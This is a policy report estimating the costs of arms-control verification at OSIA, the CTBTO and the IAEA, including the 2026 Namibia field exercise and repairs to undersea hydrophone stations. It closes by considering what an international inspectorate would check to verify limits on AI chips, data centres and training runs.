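Only a large exercise can test whether all the parts work together. The CTBTO has held three, in Kazakhstan in 2008, Jordan in 2014 and Namibia in 2026. A paper on the first two exercises recommended better logistics, better integration of data and more regional training, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Federica Petrucci Co-Authored a CTBTO Research Fellowship Paper*.

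The third exercise came a year late. After Sri Lanka withdrew as host in February 2025, the CTBTO returned to Namibia's 2022 offer, which Namibia confirmed in November 2025. Scoop, a New Zealand news site, reported that a 2024 rehearsal in Hungary had a search area of 382 square kilometres and a base of 6,000 square metres.

The Namibian exercise began on 10 October 2026 in the Erongo region, on the Atlantic coast, and was due to end on 20 November. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that it involved about 250 people, 150 tonnes of equipment brought by sea and air, and a temporary base in the town of Swakopmund. The search area was about 900 square kilometres, close to the treaty's limit. In 2025 the planners had expected only 200 participants, according to Summers and Bramnik's *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise 2026 (IFE26)*.

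An outside group of experts wrote the exercise's scenario and hid the evidence, without using any nuclear material. Some participants played the inspectors, and others played the government under inspection or the governments that had requested the inspection, while external evaluators watched. If the inspection team had its full 40 members, there were about five other people for each inspector (own arithmetic). Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) was published on 5 November, while the exercise was still running, so it does not include the evaluators' findings.

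The field exercise in Erongo, Namibia, cost N$150 million, according to Hartman (2026), *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*. At an assumed rate of 16 to 18 Namibian dollars to the US dollar, that is $8.3 million to $9.4 million, or about $35,000 per participant (own arithmetic). It is unclear whether the sum includes the equipment, much of which the CTBTO already owned, or the pay of the experts governments sent.

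### What readiness costs

The table estimates what the CTBTO spends each year to stay ready for on-site inspections. It assumes that a professional costs $200,000 a year and a general service employee $100,000, and it spreads the cost of the Namibian exercise over the 12 years since the one in Jordan. The figure of 33 posts in the division comes from the annual report, and the rest is this report's own arithmetic.

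| Item | People | Yearly cost, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection division | 33 | 5.8 |
| Its share of staff outside verification | 16 | 2.4 |
| Field exercise | n/a | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Total before training and equipment | 49 | about 9 |

Training, equipment and smaller exercises would raise the total. Splitting the whole $139.3 million in proportion to verification staff gives the inspection division a rough ceiling of $21 million (own arithmetic). That is almost certainly too high, because the stations cost far more per staff member than the inspectors do.

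The lower figure of $9 million would have paid for 18 to 36 INF missions at the earlier estimate of $250,000 to $500,000 each (own arithmetic). The CTBTO carries out no inspections with that money, although the prospect of one may discourage a government from testing once the treaty is in force.

A real inspection would need no role players, but it could last longer than the six-week exercise in Namibia and would need much the same freight, base and laboratory. If it cost about as much as the exercise, one inspection a year would roughly double the CTBTO's on-site inspection spending (own assumption and arithmetic).

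## What the global monitoring network costs to build, run and replace

The CTBTO spends far more on its monitoring network, which would give states a reason to request an inspection, than on preparing for inspections. Its budgets from 1997 to 2025 came to $1,773 million plus €1,175 million, or about $3.15 billion at the July 2025 exchange rate, according to the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). About 80 per cent of that went to verification. The total includes $557.6 million for the Capital Investment Fund, which pays for installing and upgrading stations.

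The remaining verification money, about $1.96 billion, paid for running stations, analysing their data and preparing for inspections. Building and upgrading the network has cost about $1 for every $3.50 spent on these activities (own arithmetic). None of these sums is adjusted for inflation, so the total in 2025 dollars would be higher.

### Four kinds of station

By the end of 2025, the CTBTO had certified 293 of the 321 planned stations as meeting its technical standards and had installed eight more. It had also certified 14 of the 16 laboratories that re-examine air samples. The table adds the share of expected data that certified stations delivered in 2024 and the number of replacement projects that the CTBTO lists for 2025, counted by type for this report.

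| Type | Planned | Certified | Installed, not certified | Data delivered, 2024 | Replacement projects, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 | 1 | 87.8% | 12 |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 | 7 | 84.1% | 4 |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | 0 | 84.5% | 0 |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | 0 | 97.5% | 14 |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 | 0 | 95.5% | 32 |
| Total | 321 | 293 | 8 | n/a | 62 |

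Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground. Primary stations send data to Vienna continuously, and auxiliary stations send it when the data centre there requests more data on an event. Infrasound stations detect sound too low for people to hear, using groups of pressure sensors.

Radionuclide stations draw air through a filter and measure the radiation from the trapped particles. Forty of them will also measure radioactive xenon, a gas that can leak from an underground explosion when the particles stay buried. By the end of 2025, 32 of these gas systems were in place. They deliver less data than the particle samplers, 87.3 per cent in 2024. Radionuclide stations make up about a quarter of the installed network but just over half of the replacement projects (own arithmetic), so they are probably expensive to maintain.

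The hydroacoustic network has eleven stations. Six use hydrophones, underwater microphones that hang in a layer of the ocean where sound travels thousands of kilometres, and a cable carries their signals to an island or coast. The other five use ordinary seismometers on steep coastlines, which record the vibration when a sound wave in the water hits land. *The Hydroacoustic Network of the CTBT International Monitoring System* (2022) notes that some energy is lost at that point, and that it is hard to work out where a wave came from using one seismometer. This can be worked out using three hydrophones set about two kilometres apart, but hydrophones cost vastly more to deploy and maintain than a coastal seismometer.

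The CTBTO's annual report does not divide costs by station type, but the capital fund allows a rough estimate of the cost of building the cheaper types. If the six hydrophone stations cost $20 million to $25 million each, in line with the cases described below, and the fund paid for them all, it had $408 million to $438 million left for the other 295 installed stations, or about $1.4 million to $1.5 million each. If donors paid for all the hydrophone stations, the figure rises to $1.9 million (own assumptions and arithmetic).

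These figures don't show the differences between the cheaper types. They also overstate the cost of building, because the fund has paid for upgrades too. But some stations cost the fund little at first because, as Mayhew and Höfter explain, the CTBTO took over existing national ones. That sped up early progress but left the network with some equipment that was already old.

### From the station to the bulletin

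At each station, a computer collects the readings and adds a digital signature so that analysts can tell whether anyone has altered the data. A contractor's network of satellite, mobile and land links carries the data to Vienna. In 2025 the network moved an average of 36 gigabytes a day, including analysed results sent to member states.

The link was available 96.6 per cent of the time, below its target of 99.5 per cent. When the CTBTO excluded sites with long power cuts or maintenance work, the figure was 99.6 per cent, so the shortfall came mostly from problems at the stations.

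In Vienna, software looks for signals that reached several stations at times consistent with a single event, and estimates where and when the event happened. In 2025 the member states' technical working group approved a machine-learning program called NET-VISA to produce this first list of events. Analysts check and correct the list, which becomes the Reviewed Event Bulletin. Other analysts examine the radionuclide readings and use weather models to trace the air back to its possible origins. Governments receive both the raw data and the results.

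The next table lists the staff and money for these steps. All pay figures are this report's own calculations, using the rates assumed earlier for the CTBTO's staff. The replacement figure is the amount the CTBTO drew from the capital fund in 2025. The $68 million is that year's General Fund spending minus pay for all 325 staff.

| Step | Who does it | CTBTO staff | Yearly cost, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
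| Recording and sending data | Local operators and a communications contractor | None | Up to 68 |
| Supporting and replacing stations | Monitoring division | 78 | 12.5 in pay, 23.5 in replacement |
| Processing and analysis | Data centre | 103 | 19.1 in pay |
| Judging an event | Member states | None | States' own budgets |

The first row is a ceiling because the same $68 million also covers software, travel, offices and inspection equipment.

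### What the average station costs to run

The CTBTO's 2025 budget of $139.3 million comes to about $463,000 for each of the 301 installed stations. The figure is between $482,000 and $501,000 if the euro is worth $1.10 to $1.20 (own arithmetic).

This average overstates what another station would cost to run, because it includes the cost of lawyers, inspectors, analysts and administrators, which would not rise in proportion to the number of stations. It also counts all 301 stations, but host states pay for the upkeep of the 117 installed auxiliary seismic stations, so the CTBTO pays to run only about 184. Dividing the budget by 184 gives $757,000 per station (own arithmetic).

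The $68 million for non-staff costs gives a better limit. If all of it went to the 184 stations, each would cost about $370,000 a year to run, or about $185,000 if half went to other things (own assumption and arithmetic). Based on the pay estimate for the monitoring division, staff in Vienna who support the stations would add about $42,000 per installed station. These figures exclude the cost of replacing a station or of a sudden failure at sea.

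### Repairs at the bottom of the sea

In 2010 a tsunami destroyed the hydrophone station at Robinson Crusoe Island, about 670 kilometres off the coast of Chile. Rebuilding it took four years and cost over $20 million, according to the CTBTO's *Welcome back HA03*. That is enough to run an average station, at no more than $370,000 a year, for more than 50 years, and equals about 14 per cent of the CTBTO's 2025 budget (own arithmetic).

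The station at the Crozet Islands, in the southern Indian Ocean, was in the same price range. The United States pledged up to $25.5 million to rebuild it, which the CTBTO's *Large voluntary contribution by the United States* described as the largest single gift of its kind at the time. The location caused much of the difficulty. *Installation of IMS Hydroacoustic Station HA04 Crozet* (2017) explains that only ships can reach the islands and that the nearest port is almost 3,000 kilometres away. Crews could work only during a short period in the southern summer. The station was certified in June 2017, after almost 20 years of effort.

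The network lost 12 years of data to a failure near Diego Garcia, also in the Indian Ocean. The station there, HA8, has one set of three hydrophones to the south and another to the north. In March 2014 the cable to the northern set broke 189 kilometres from shore, cutting power to its hydrophones. Eight years later, logistical and political obstacles were still delaying the repair.

A cable ship finally sailed from Singapore in 2026. According to the CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired*, the crew lowered a hook more than 1.5 kilometres to the seabed to cut the cable and hold the end. They lifted the seaward end first and tested it on board, because the repair would have been pointless if the hydrophones were dead. The hydrophones still worked, so the crew spliced in a new section of cable, and data reached Vienna on 17 June. The United States and the United Kingdom were the main donors. The CTBTO's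 account gives no price but presents the repair as cheaper than a full rebuild. All 11 hydroacoustic stations now work.

The treaty's negotiators considered buoys that would send only summaries of events. They chose cabled hydrophones, which cost more to install but less to run and gave better data, according to Lawrence, in *The CTBTO Hydroacoustic Network at 25 years*. The running cost stays low only as long as nothing breaks. If a $20 million failure happens every ten years, it adds an average of $2 million a year, or about $333,000 for each of the six hydrophone stations (own assumption and arithmetic). That would nearly double the highest estimate of their normal running cost, and the $20 million would be due all at once.

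Repair costs also depend on which part fails. Zampolli, Çorakçı and Metz expect shore electronics to last about five years, hydrophones more than 25 to 30, and cable well over 40 (*Lifecycle of IMS hydroacoustic hydrophone stations, and technical approach to their sustainment*). Anchors, fishing gear and undersea landslides can break a cable long before it wears out. Zampolli and colleagues therefore recommend replacing the electronics on a schedule and each underwater part only when it fails. CTBTO engineers are developing connectors that would let a ship detach one hydrophone without disturbing the others, but the system still needs testing. Depth will remain a problem. Most of the cables lie no deeper than 2,500 metres, but the one at Wake Island in the Pacific reaches about 5,200 metres, according to the CTBTO's *Technical description of the IMS Hydroacoustic Network* (2026).

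### An ageing network

Running equipment until it fails makes sense for a submarine cable but not for most of the network. The oldest stations have been running for about 25 years. In September 2025 the head of the monitoring division and a colleague warned that many stations were at or near the end of their service life and that spare parts were running out. Perez Campos and Grobbelaar (2025), in *The development of a long term strategy*, classed 36 per cent of stations as needing large-scale replacement and 51 per cent as in normal operation. The rest were being installed or undergoing major improvements.

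If that 36 per cent applies to the 301 installed stations, about 108 need replacing. The CTBTO worked on 62 replacement projects in 2025 and finished 13. At 13 a year, it would need more than eight years to clear the backlog (own arithmetic), and other stations would age in the meantime. The backlog has grown partly by choice, because the CTBTO saves money by deliberately leaving some equipment in place well past its planned life while it still works. That is sensible as long as someone is tracking which parts are likely to fail.

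In 2023 the CTBTO proposed a plan for what it calls sustainment, meaning the upkeep, repair and replacement of stations. The first stage covered urgent needs in 2024 and 2025. For the second, engineers used manufacturers' data, failure records and operators' reports to estimate how long each part of a station lasts. They then projected the cost over 20 years from 2026. They set out the results in seven papers for member states, with different financial scenarios, and presented priced options in 2025. The plan includes a review every six years.

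Perez Campos and Grobbelaar wrote that the estimates suggested "a critical funding gap" but gave no sum. If the whole network needs replacing every 20 years, and this costs what the capital fund has received so far, replacement would average $28 million a year. Adjusting for inflation as if the fund had received all the money in 2007 raises this to about $43 million. The fund spent $23.5 million in 2025, so the gap would be between $4 million and $20 million a year (own assumptions and arithmetic). The real gap could be smaller, because the fund has already paid for some replacements, or larger, because the estimate leaves out the backlog and anything that donors or host states paid for.

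Member states gave up a cash surplus, and $9.9 million of it will go to sustainment in 2026 and 2027. Spread over two years, that would about cover the lower estimate of the gap but only a quarter of the higher one (own arithmetic). The surplus is not a regular source of income.

Governments disagree about how much maintenance the network should get before the treaty is in force. Mayhew and Höfter report that some argue the stations are there provisionally, for testing, and do not need full maintenance yet. In October 2025 the G-77 and China (2025), a group of developing countries, similarly described the network as "provisional and testing in nature". They asked for no real growth in the budget where feasible and for training to be part of the sustainment plan. Japan strongly supported the network but also called for a frozen budget (Kaifu, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Mr. Atsushi Kaifu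 at the 68th Session*). By May 2026 other members were worried about the two-year budget freeze. The European Union's *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-ninth session* (2026) shared the concern of the CTBTO's financial advisers about the freeze's effect on sustainment and the growing backlog.

Waiting saves money only if parts, suppliers and skills will still be available later at a similar price. Perez Campos and Grobbelaar list the loss of all three among the risks of delay, along with many stations failing at once because they are the same age. They work for the organisation that would receive the extra money, so their warnings deserve some caution, but the 12 years of lost data from HA8 support them. The states that want to wait also have a reasonable point, because if the treaty never enters into force, the full standard of upkeep would serve a legal purpose that never arrived.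 But the network is already detecting explosions, which it can do without the treaty being in force.

### What host states pay

Auxiliary seismic stations are the largest group in the network, and the CTBTO doesn't pay most of their running costs. Under the treaty, the host state pays to operate, maintain and guard the station. The CTBTO pays to authenticate the data and send it to Vienna, and this usually includes paying for the station's computer and backup power supply. Every $50,000 a year that hosts spend on each of the 117 stations adds about $5.9 million a year to the network's real cost (own arithmetic).

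The arrangement works well where the station belongs to a national network with its own maintenance programme. Many developing countries have no such network, and stations there tend to stop working. The European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have helped pay for them. In 2025, two stations in Indonesia and one in Kazakhstan resumed operating, and the CTBTO bought new equipment for five others, in Bangladesh, Djibouti, Morocco, Peru and the Philippines. Engineers have prepared a first estimate of what the whole auxiliary group needs, and member states are discussing how to treat it.

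Host countries also support other types of station. Macquarie Island, between Australia and Antarctica, has a radionuclide station that could not operate without the island's Australian research base, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *CTBTO inspects Macquarie Island monitoring site*. The CTBTO's accounts do not include the cost of the base's ships, power and staff. An organisation that had to staff such places itself would pay much more per station.

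### What the network has detected

The network detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. The table's figures come from Pérez Campos (2025), *Sustainment of the International Monitoring System*. The last column is the area within which analysts were confident the explosion took place. The facilities installed include laboratories.

| Test | Magnitude | Facilities installed | Stations that detected it | Area, square km |
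|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 180 | 22 | 880 |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 252 | 61 | 265 |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 286 | 96 | 181 |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | 301 | 102 | 193 |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | 302 | 108 | 153 |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 304 | 134 | 109 |

The estimates became more precise partly because the network grew and partly because the explosions got larger. The tests of February 2013 and January 2016 were almost the same size. The network had 15 more facilities for the second test but located it slightly less precisely. Most of the improvement from extra stations had probably come by 2013, at least for this part of the world. The remaining gaps in the network matter more for other regions and for smaller explosions.

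A smaller estimated area makes a later inspection cheaper. The 2006 estimate would have covered most of the 1,000 square kilometres that inspectors may search, while the 2017 estimate would have covered only about a ninth (own arithmetic).

North Korea's six tests are a limited trial of the network, since they took place at one known site and North Korea announced them and did not try to hide them. Other instruments also recorded them. In 2017 an ordinary seismometer on Wake Island, about 4,300 kilometres from the test site, recorded the large underground explosion more clearly than the more expensive hydrophones there. The hydrophones justify their cost mainly by covering the oceans. The CTBTO adds a common set of data that all 187 member states can check for themselves, including those with no seismic network or satellites.

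Dividing $3.15 billion by six tests gives about $524 million per detection (own arithmetic). This figure is a poor measure of the network's value, because the network is also meant to deter tests, and nobody can count the tests it deterred. The data also have other uses, such as tsunami warnings, for which 22 states had signed agreements by the end of 2025.

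## The two models on one scale, with the IAEA and OPCW beside them

Staff, money, sites and visits are easier to compare between organisations than the value of what they detect. The table compares OSIA in its first full year and in 1996 with the CTBTO in 2025 and with the safeguards inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that governments do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. All sums are in 2025 dollars, and "unknown" means that no source cited here gives the figure.

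| Measure | OSIA, 1989 | OSIA, 1996 | CTBTO, 2025 | IAEA safeguards, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | about 200 (sourced) | over 840 (sourced) | 325 (sourced) | 350 inspectors (sourced), other staff unknown |
| Yearly cost | $104 million (calculated) | unknown | $145–151 million (calculated) | unknown |
| Sites covered | 161 bases and plants (calculated) | over 100 under START (sourced), others unknown | 301 stations (calculated) | over 1,300 facilities and other locations (sourced) |
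| Visits in a year | 225–245 (calculated) | about 130 (calculated) | none (sourced) | nearly 3,000 (sourced) |
| Cost per staff member | $519,000 (calculated) | unknown | $446,000–464,000 (calculated) | unknown |
| Cost per site or station | $645,000 (calculated) | unknown | $482,000–501,000 (calculated) | unknown |
| Share of staff in fieldwork or analysis | unknown | unknown | 67% (sourced) | unknown |

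The CTBTO counts 67 per cent of its staff as verification staff, including the engineers who support the stations. Data analysts and inspection staff alone make up 42 per cent (own arithmetic).

The figure of 130 OSIA visits in 1996 combines 76 to 86 START and INF visits, assuming both sides used their full quotas, with 49 inspections under the conventional forces treaty. Willford records that American teams led 38 of these inspections and received 11 between November 1995 and March 1996, when the treaty required an extra round of checks. He equates that workload with a normal year's. The START sites come from the treaty's baseline period in 1995, when American teams made 73 inspections and escorted 36 in 120 days.

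If OSIA had spent as much per person in 1996 as in 1989, its budget would have been about $436 million (own arithmetic). Spending per person in 1989 is a poor guide to later years, so the table marks the cell as unknown.

### Routine inspection for 190 countries

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to let the IAEA check all their fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. The IAEA made nearly 3,000 "in-field verifications" in 191 states in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It made slightly more than 3,000 in each of the previous two years.

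In 2023 inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field, the IAEA's head of safeguards told Nuclear Engineering International, or just under five days per verification. An INF team of ten away for six days used 60 person-days, about 13 times as many (own arithmetic). The typical IAEA visit therefore probably involves one or two people for a few days. On an average day, about 38 inspectors are in the field (own arithmetic). heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* gives the only count of inspectors. If that count is right, each spends about 40 days a year in the field (own arithmetic).

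Devices let the IAEA keep its visits short. In 2025 it maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit. Watching 1,400 places in person day and night would take 7,000 people, at five per position (own arithmetic). Some cameras must overlap, so they replace fewer people than that, but still many times the size of the inspectorate. The IAEA also collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, about two for each facility it covers.

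The IAEA's accounts for 2024 show expenses of €747.8 million for the whole agency, or about €249,000 per verification. At an assumed $1.10 per euro, that is $274,000, close to the lower end of the $250,000 to $500,000 estimated for an INF mission. The true average must be much lower, because the total also covers other work. In 2024 the IAEA was helping 100 countries to regulate radiation safety, and it ran a training centre for nuclear security near Vienna.

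A narrower estimate starts from the €423.3 million that member states paid in assessed contributions. If safeguards took 30 to 40 per cent of that, they would cost $140 million to $186 million a year, or about $47,000 to $62,000 per verification. Each day in the field would cost $10,000 to $13,000, compared with $4,200 to $8,300 per person-day for an INF mission (own assumptions and arithmetic). On those figures, an IAEA visit is cheap because it is short, but its daily cost is higher because each day in the field covers more of the cost of cameras, laboratories and analysts. Voluntary contributions, which made up about a third of the agency's revenue (own arithmetic), could raise the safeguards figure.

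The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, is the other body that inspects routinely for many governments. It verifies the destruction of chemical weapons and visits commercial chemical plants. The table omits it because every entry would be "unknown". This is a serious gap because the cost of visiting private companies can't be learned from OSIA's missile bases or the CTBTO's stations.

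In the second half of 1994, the United States and Russia inspected five of each other's chemical weapons sites. According to Willford's dates, the American team's first visit, to a storage site at Pochep, lasted seven days, and its last, at Cheboksary, lasted 17. Russian visits to sites in Arkansas and Utah lasted five or six days (own count). Commercial plants could take less time to inspect than these military sites, but the range suggests that a single average for all chemical sites would be a poor planning figure.

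### What makes costs grow

The next table shows how each type of cost changes when an organisation adds a site. The sensor figure is this report's own calculation. It is the sum of a station's running cost, the cost of the Vienna staff who support it and an average share of replacement spending in 2025.

| Cost | Grows with | Effect of one more site |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting inspectors | Number of visits and days per visit | None, if the number of visits stays the same |
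| Resident inspectors | Positions filled day and night | At least five people per position |
| Sensors | Number of stations and their age | About $305,000–490,000 a year |
| Host's preparation | Every site that inspectors could choose | Plans, rehearsals and covers for secrets |
| Data analysis | Volume and difficulty of the data | Small |
| Headquarters | Members, languages and legal agreements | Almost none |

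The IAEA's experience shows that visits need not rise with the number of sites. Its summary for 2024 reports that the amount of nuclear material and the number of facilities under safeguards are still increasing, yet the number of verifications has stayed at about 3,000 for three years. Each facility therefore gets a slightly smaller share of the inspectors' time. The budget is one likely reason, because *The Agency's Budget Update for 2025* held the regular budget to zero real growth.

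Inspection staff grow in steps because an agency hires whole teams. DTRA's five New START teams had far more people than their missions needed, so on paper the agency could have doubled its visits without hiring anyone and paid only for the extra travel. Below a certain number of visits, an agency pays to keep a team ready, however few visits it makes.

Setting up a resident post takes a lot of equipment and work, however long the post lasts. In January 1995 OSIA sent 26 people to Pavlohrad in Ukraine to monitor a missile factory under START. They brought more than 140,000 pounds (64 tonnes) of equipment by air from Germany and then by truck. Ukraine had declared the end of missile production there in 1992 and argued that the treaty did not allow monitoring beyond May 1995. After talks between the two presidents, the Americans closed the post on 31 May in return for periodic suspect-site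 inspections of the plant. Removing everything took another three to four weeks. They had shipped almost half a tonne of equipment for each day of monitoring (own arithmetic).

Sensors cost money every year even when they detect nothing. In 2025 the CTBTO gave maintenance or technical support to over 130 stations, made repair or maintenance visits to 18, and delivered 350 shipments to host countries. An inspection agency is unlikely to build up a replacement backlog like the CTBTO's, because its main asset is trained people, who need refresher courses every year but don't all have to be replaced at once.

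Some headquarters costs depend on how many governments an organisation serves. If the CTBTO's network doubled, its 107 staff outside verification would not double, and nor would its data analysts. Together with the inspection division and the quality managers, these two groups are paid about $42 million at the rates assumed earlier. Between 29 and 52 per cent of the CTBTO's yearly cost would stay the same if the network doubled, depending on how much of its other spending goes on stations. Doubling the number of stations would therefore raise the yearly cost by roughly 50 to 70 per cent (own assumptions and arithmetic).

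Fixed costs can still rise when the workload does not. The IAEA's spending on salaries and benefits rose by 14.6 per cent in 2024, though its number of verifications barely changed. Much of the increase came from new donor-funded posts and UN-wide pay rules, both of which affect the whole agency, not just safeguards.

### Corrections to the comparison

OSIA's $104 million is the least reliable cost in the main table. Adding the highest plausible military pay and the aircraft lease that planners rejected ($10 million and $50 million in 1989 prices) would bring it to about $260 million, two and a half times the published budget. Satellites matter even more, because one per cent of the price of a single photographic satellite, using the Congressional Budget Office's 1990 guess, would add another 30 to 41 per cent to the original $104 million (own arithmetic).

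Adding the missing costs changes the CTBTO's total much less. If host states spend $50,000 a year on each auxiliary seismic station, and 50 governments each employ two analysts at $100,000 to study the data, these costs come to about $16 million, or 11 per cent of the budget (own assumptions and arithmetic). A few governments with large seismic laboratories may spend far more, but they would probably run those laboratories anyway.

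OSIA also worked for one government. An international version would need more administrators and lawyers, as the CTBTO does, but it would need no escorts, because each inspected state would supply its own. The records do not show which change in staffing would be larger.

Most of these adjustments change cost per staff member only modestly. Including full military pay raises OSIA's figure from $519,000 to about $649,000, while the CTBTO's actual spending in 2025, including capital, was $486,000 per person. A range of $450,000 to $650,000 is therefore reasonable for a body that buys much of its equipment and services from contractors. The range covers more than salary but excludes chartered aircraft, which would double OSIA's figure and need a separate budget line.

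Ratios that don't involve money are more dependable. An INF team spent 60 person-days away and an IAEA verification takes about five, and neither figure depends on exchange rates or on who paid for the flights. Choosing between them is difficult because they differ by a factor of 13. The INF figure is for a ten-person team searching a whole base, while the IAEA figure is for inspectors returning to a plant where seals are already in place. The rule of five people per round-the-clock position also holds, provided that remote posts get the larger allowance that Votkinsk needed.

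The cost per site is $645,000 for OSIA and about $490,000 for the CTBTO. The similarity is a coincidence, and neither figure can substitute for the other, because the two organizations' sites are different things. An OSIA site was a base under inspection that received about one and a half visits a year, while a CTBTO site is an instrument that continuously monitors other places.

Staff per visit is not a usable measure, because OSIA's ratio rose from slightly less than one in 1989 to about 6.5 in 1996 (own arithmetic) as its other duties grew. Some of those duties came from the treaties. During the extra round of conventional forces checks in 1995–96, East European teams made 163 inspections in Western Europe that could have reached an American base but did not. OSIA sent 71 liaison missions to cover these inspections, but its count of visits includes none of those missions.

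Visit counts also cannot measure what an inspectorate would catch. OSIA's teams recorded what stood at a site, the CTBTO supplies data on events, and the IAEA draws conclusions about whole countries, 189 of them for 2023. Even those conclusions depend on inspectors finding the right places to look. According to heise online, inspectors learned in 1991 that Iraq had secretly run plants to produce or enrich uranium for weapons alongside the nuclear facilities they already knew about. More visits to the known facilities would have raised the IAEA's totals but might not have revealed the secret ones.

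## What an AI compute inspectorate would have to check

No international agreement limits AI computing, so nobody has settled what inspectors would check. They could count chips, measure data centres, or examine training runs. Even if they checked every site that governments declared, they could miss hidden ones, as the IAEA's inspectors did in Iraq.

### Chips, data centres and training runs

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple calculations at the same time. Nvidia sells the best-known ones, and Google and Amazon design their own. The chips differ so much in speed that a plain count means little. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, therefore converts counts into equivalent numbers of Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.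 The conversion uses each chip's peak speed on paper, and real performance can differ.

A data centre is one or more buildings full of chips, with the power supply and cooling they need. The largest can draw as much electricity as a mid-sized city. Epoch AI counts neighbouring buildings as one data centre if they have the same owner or operator and stand less than about 10 kilometres apart. A treaty would need a similar rule, because the number of sites to inspect depends on it.

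In a training run, thousands of chips process text or other data for weeks to produce an AI model, adjusting the billions of numbers that make it up. The same chips can later run the finished model for users, which is called inference. An inspector in the building cannot see which of the two the chips are doing.

### What each limit would require

| Limit on | What inspectors would have to confirm | Closest arms-control task |
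|---|---|---|
| A country's stock of chips | How many chips it has, where they are, and that it has no others | Counting missiles, watching factories, searching for hidden sites |
| The size of a cluster | How many chips work together, at one site or across several | Counting missiles at a base |
| The computing used in one training run | What the chips computed, how many took part and for how long | Detecting a nuclear test |

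A cluster limit is the easiest of these to check with visits, because a very large site is hard to hide and its chips stay there for years. The weak point is the links between sites, so inspectors would have to check the cables as well as the chips. Epoch AI notes that a developer can join several campuses into one cluster, which is uncommon today but has worked at less than the largest scale. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, expect companies to spread training over several sites more often as it becomes harder to find enough power at one.

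A cap on single training runs forbids an event, as the test ban does, but a training run produces no shock wave and can be short. If the cap were 10²⁶ operations and the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would reach the cap in about 29 days, and the largest site in Epoch AI's records would reach it in about two days (own assumptions and arithmetic). Inspectors who came four times a year would probably miss the run, and the chips would look the same afterwards.

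### How many sites

By the end of November 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 99 AI data centres with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing. By this report's count, five American states had 37 of them, led by Texas with 15. The largest was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1,246 megawatts and about 1.48 million H100-equivalents.

The number of sites depends heavily on where a treaty sets the threshold. In June 2026, Epoch AI published estimates for each site on a shorter list. The table counts the sites above several thresholds on 11 June and the sites Epoch AI then expected to be above them by the end of the year.

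| Threshold, H100-equivalents | Sites, June 2026 | Share of listed capacity | Sites expected, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 100% | 47 |
| 50,000 | 34 | 97% | 43 |
| 100,000 | 25 | 89% | 34 |
| 300,000 | 7 | 47% | 11 |
| 500,000 | 4 | 33% | 7 |

All the counts and shares are this report's calculations. They suggest a threshold of about 100,000, which excludes more than a third of the sites but only a ninth of the capacity. This advantage may not last, because the largest site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and a fixed threshold covers more sites each year.

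The table also leaves out most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's list covered about 26 per cent of global AI computing capacity in March 2026 and 44 per cent by September, when it included 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) explains that the list concentrates on sites that will reach roughly 100 megawatts when complete, with a lower threshold outside the United States, and smaller sites are harder to find.

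The number of smaller sites can only be guessed. If about 32 million H100-equivalents were in use worldwide in September, some 18 million were at sites outside the list. At an average of 20,000 to 50,000 per site, that would be another 360 to 900 sites (own assumptions and arithmetic).

Pilz and colleagues used a moving threshold, which may suit a treaty better because it rises with the technology. They included any system that, when it started up, had at least 1 per cent of the performance of the world's leading system. About 500 systems qualified between 2019 and early 2025, covering 10 to 20 per cent of existing capacity. One per cent of Colossus 2 is now about 15,000 H100-equivalents (own arithmetic), so the same rule today would include at least several hundred sites, and many of the older systems would drop out.

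Only four of the 39 sites operating in June were outside the United States, one each in China, Malaysia, Indonesia and Portugal (own count). Epoch AI's coverage is most thorough for the United States, so this count understates the rest of the world. Its *AI chips* estimates from customs data that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Pilz and colleagues, using a different kind of count, put the shares at 75 and 15 per cent in early 2025.

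The threshold also matters politically. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity, or roughly 80,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the 2026 figure used for Colossus 2 (own arithmetic). A threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents could exempt it while covering more than 20 American sites, which Washington would be unlikely to accept.

### How many chips and factories

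Chip makers had sold about 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, buyers received about 12 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and will receive about 30 million in 2026. If each new chip equals two or three H100s, the 2026 total is 10 to 15 million chips (own arithmetic). These figures could easily be wrong by half, because chip companies do not consistently publish their sales.

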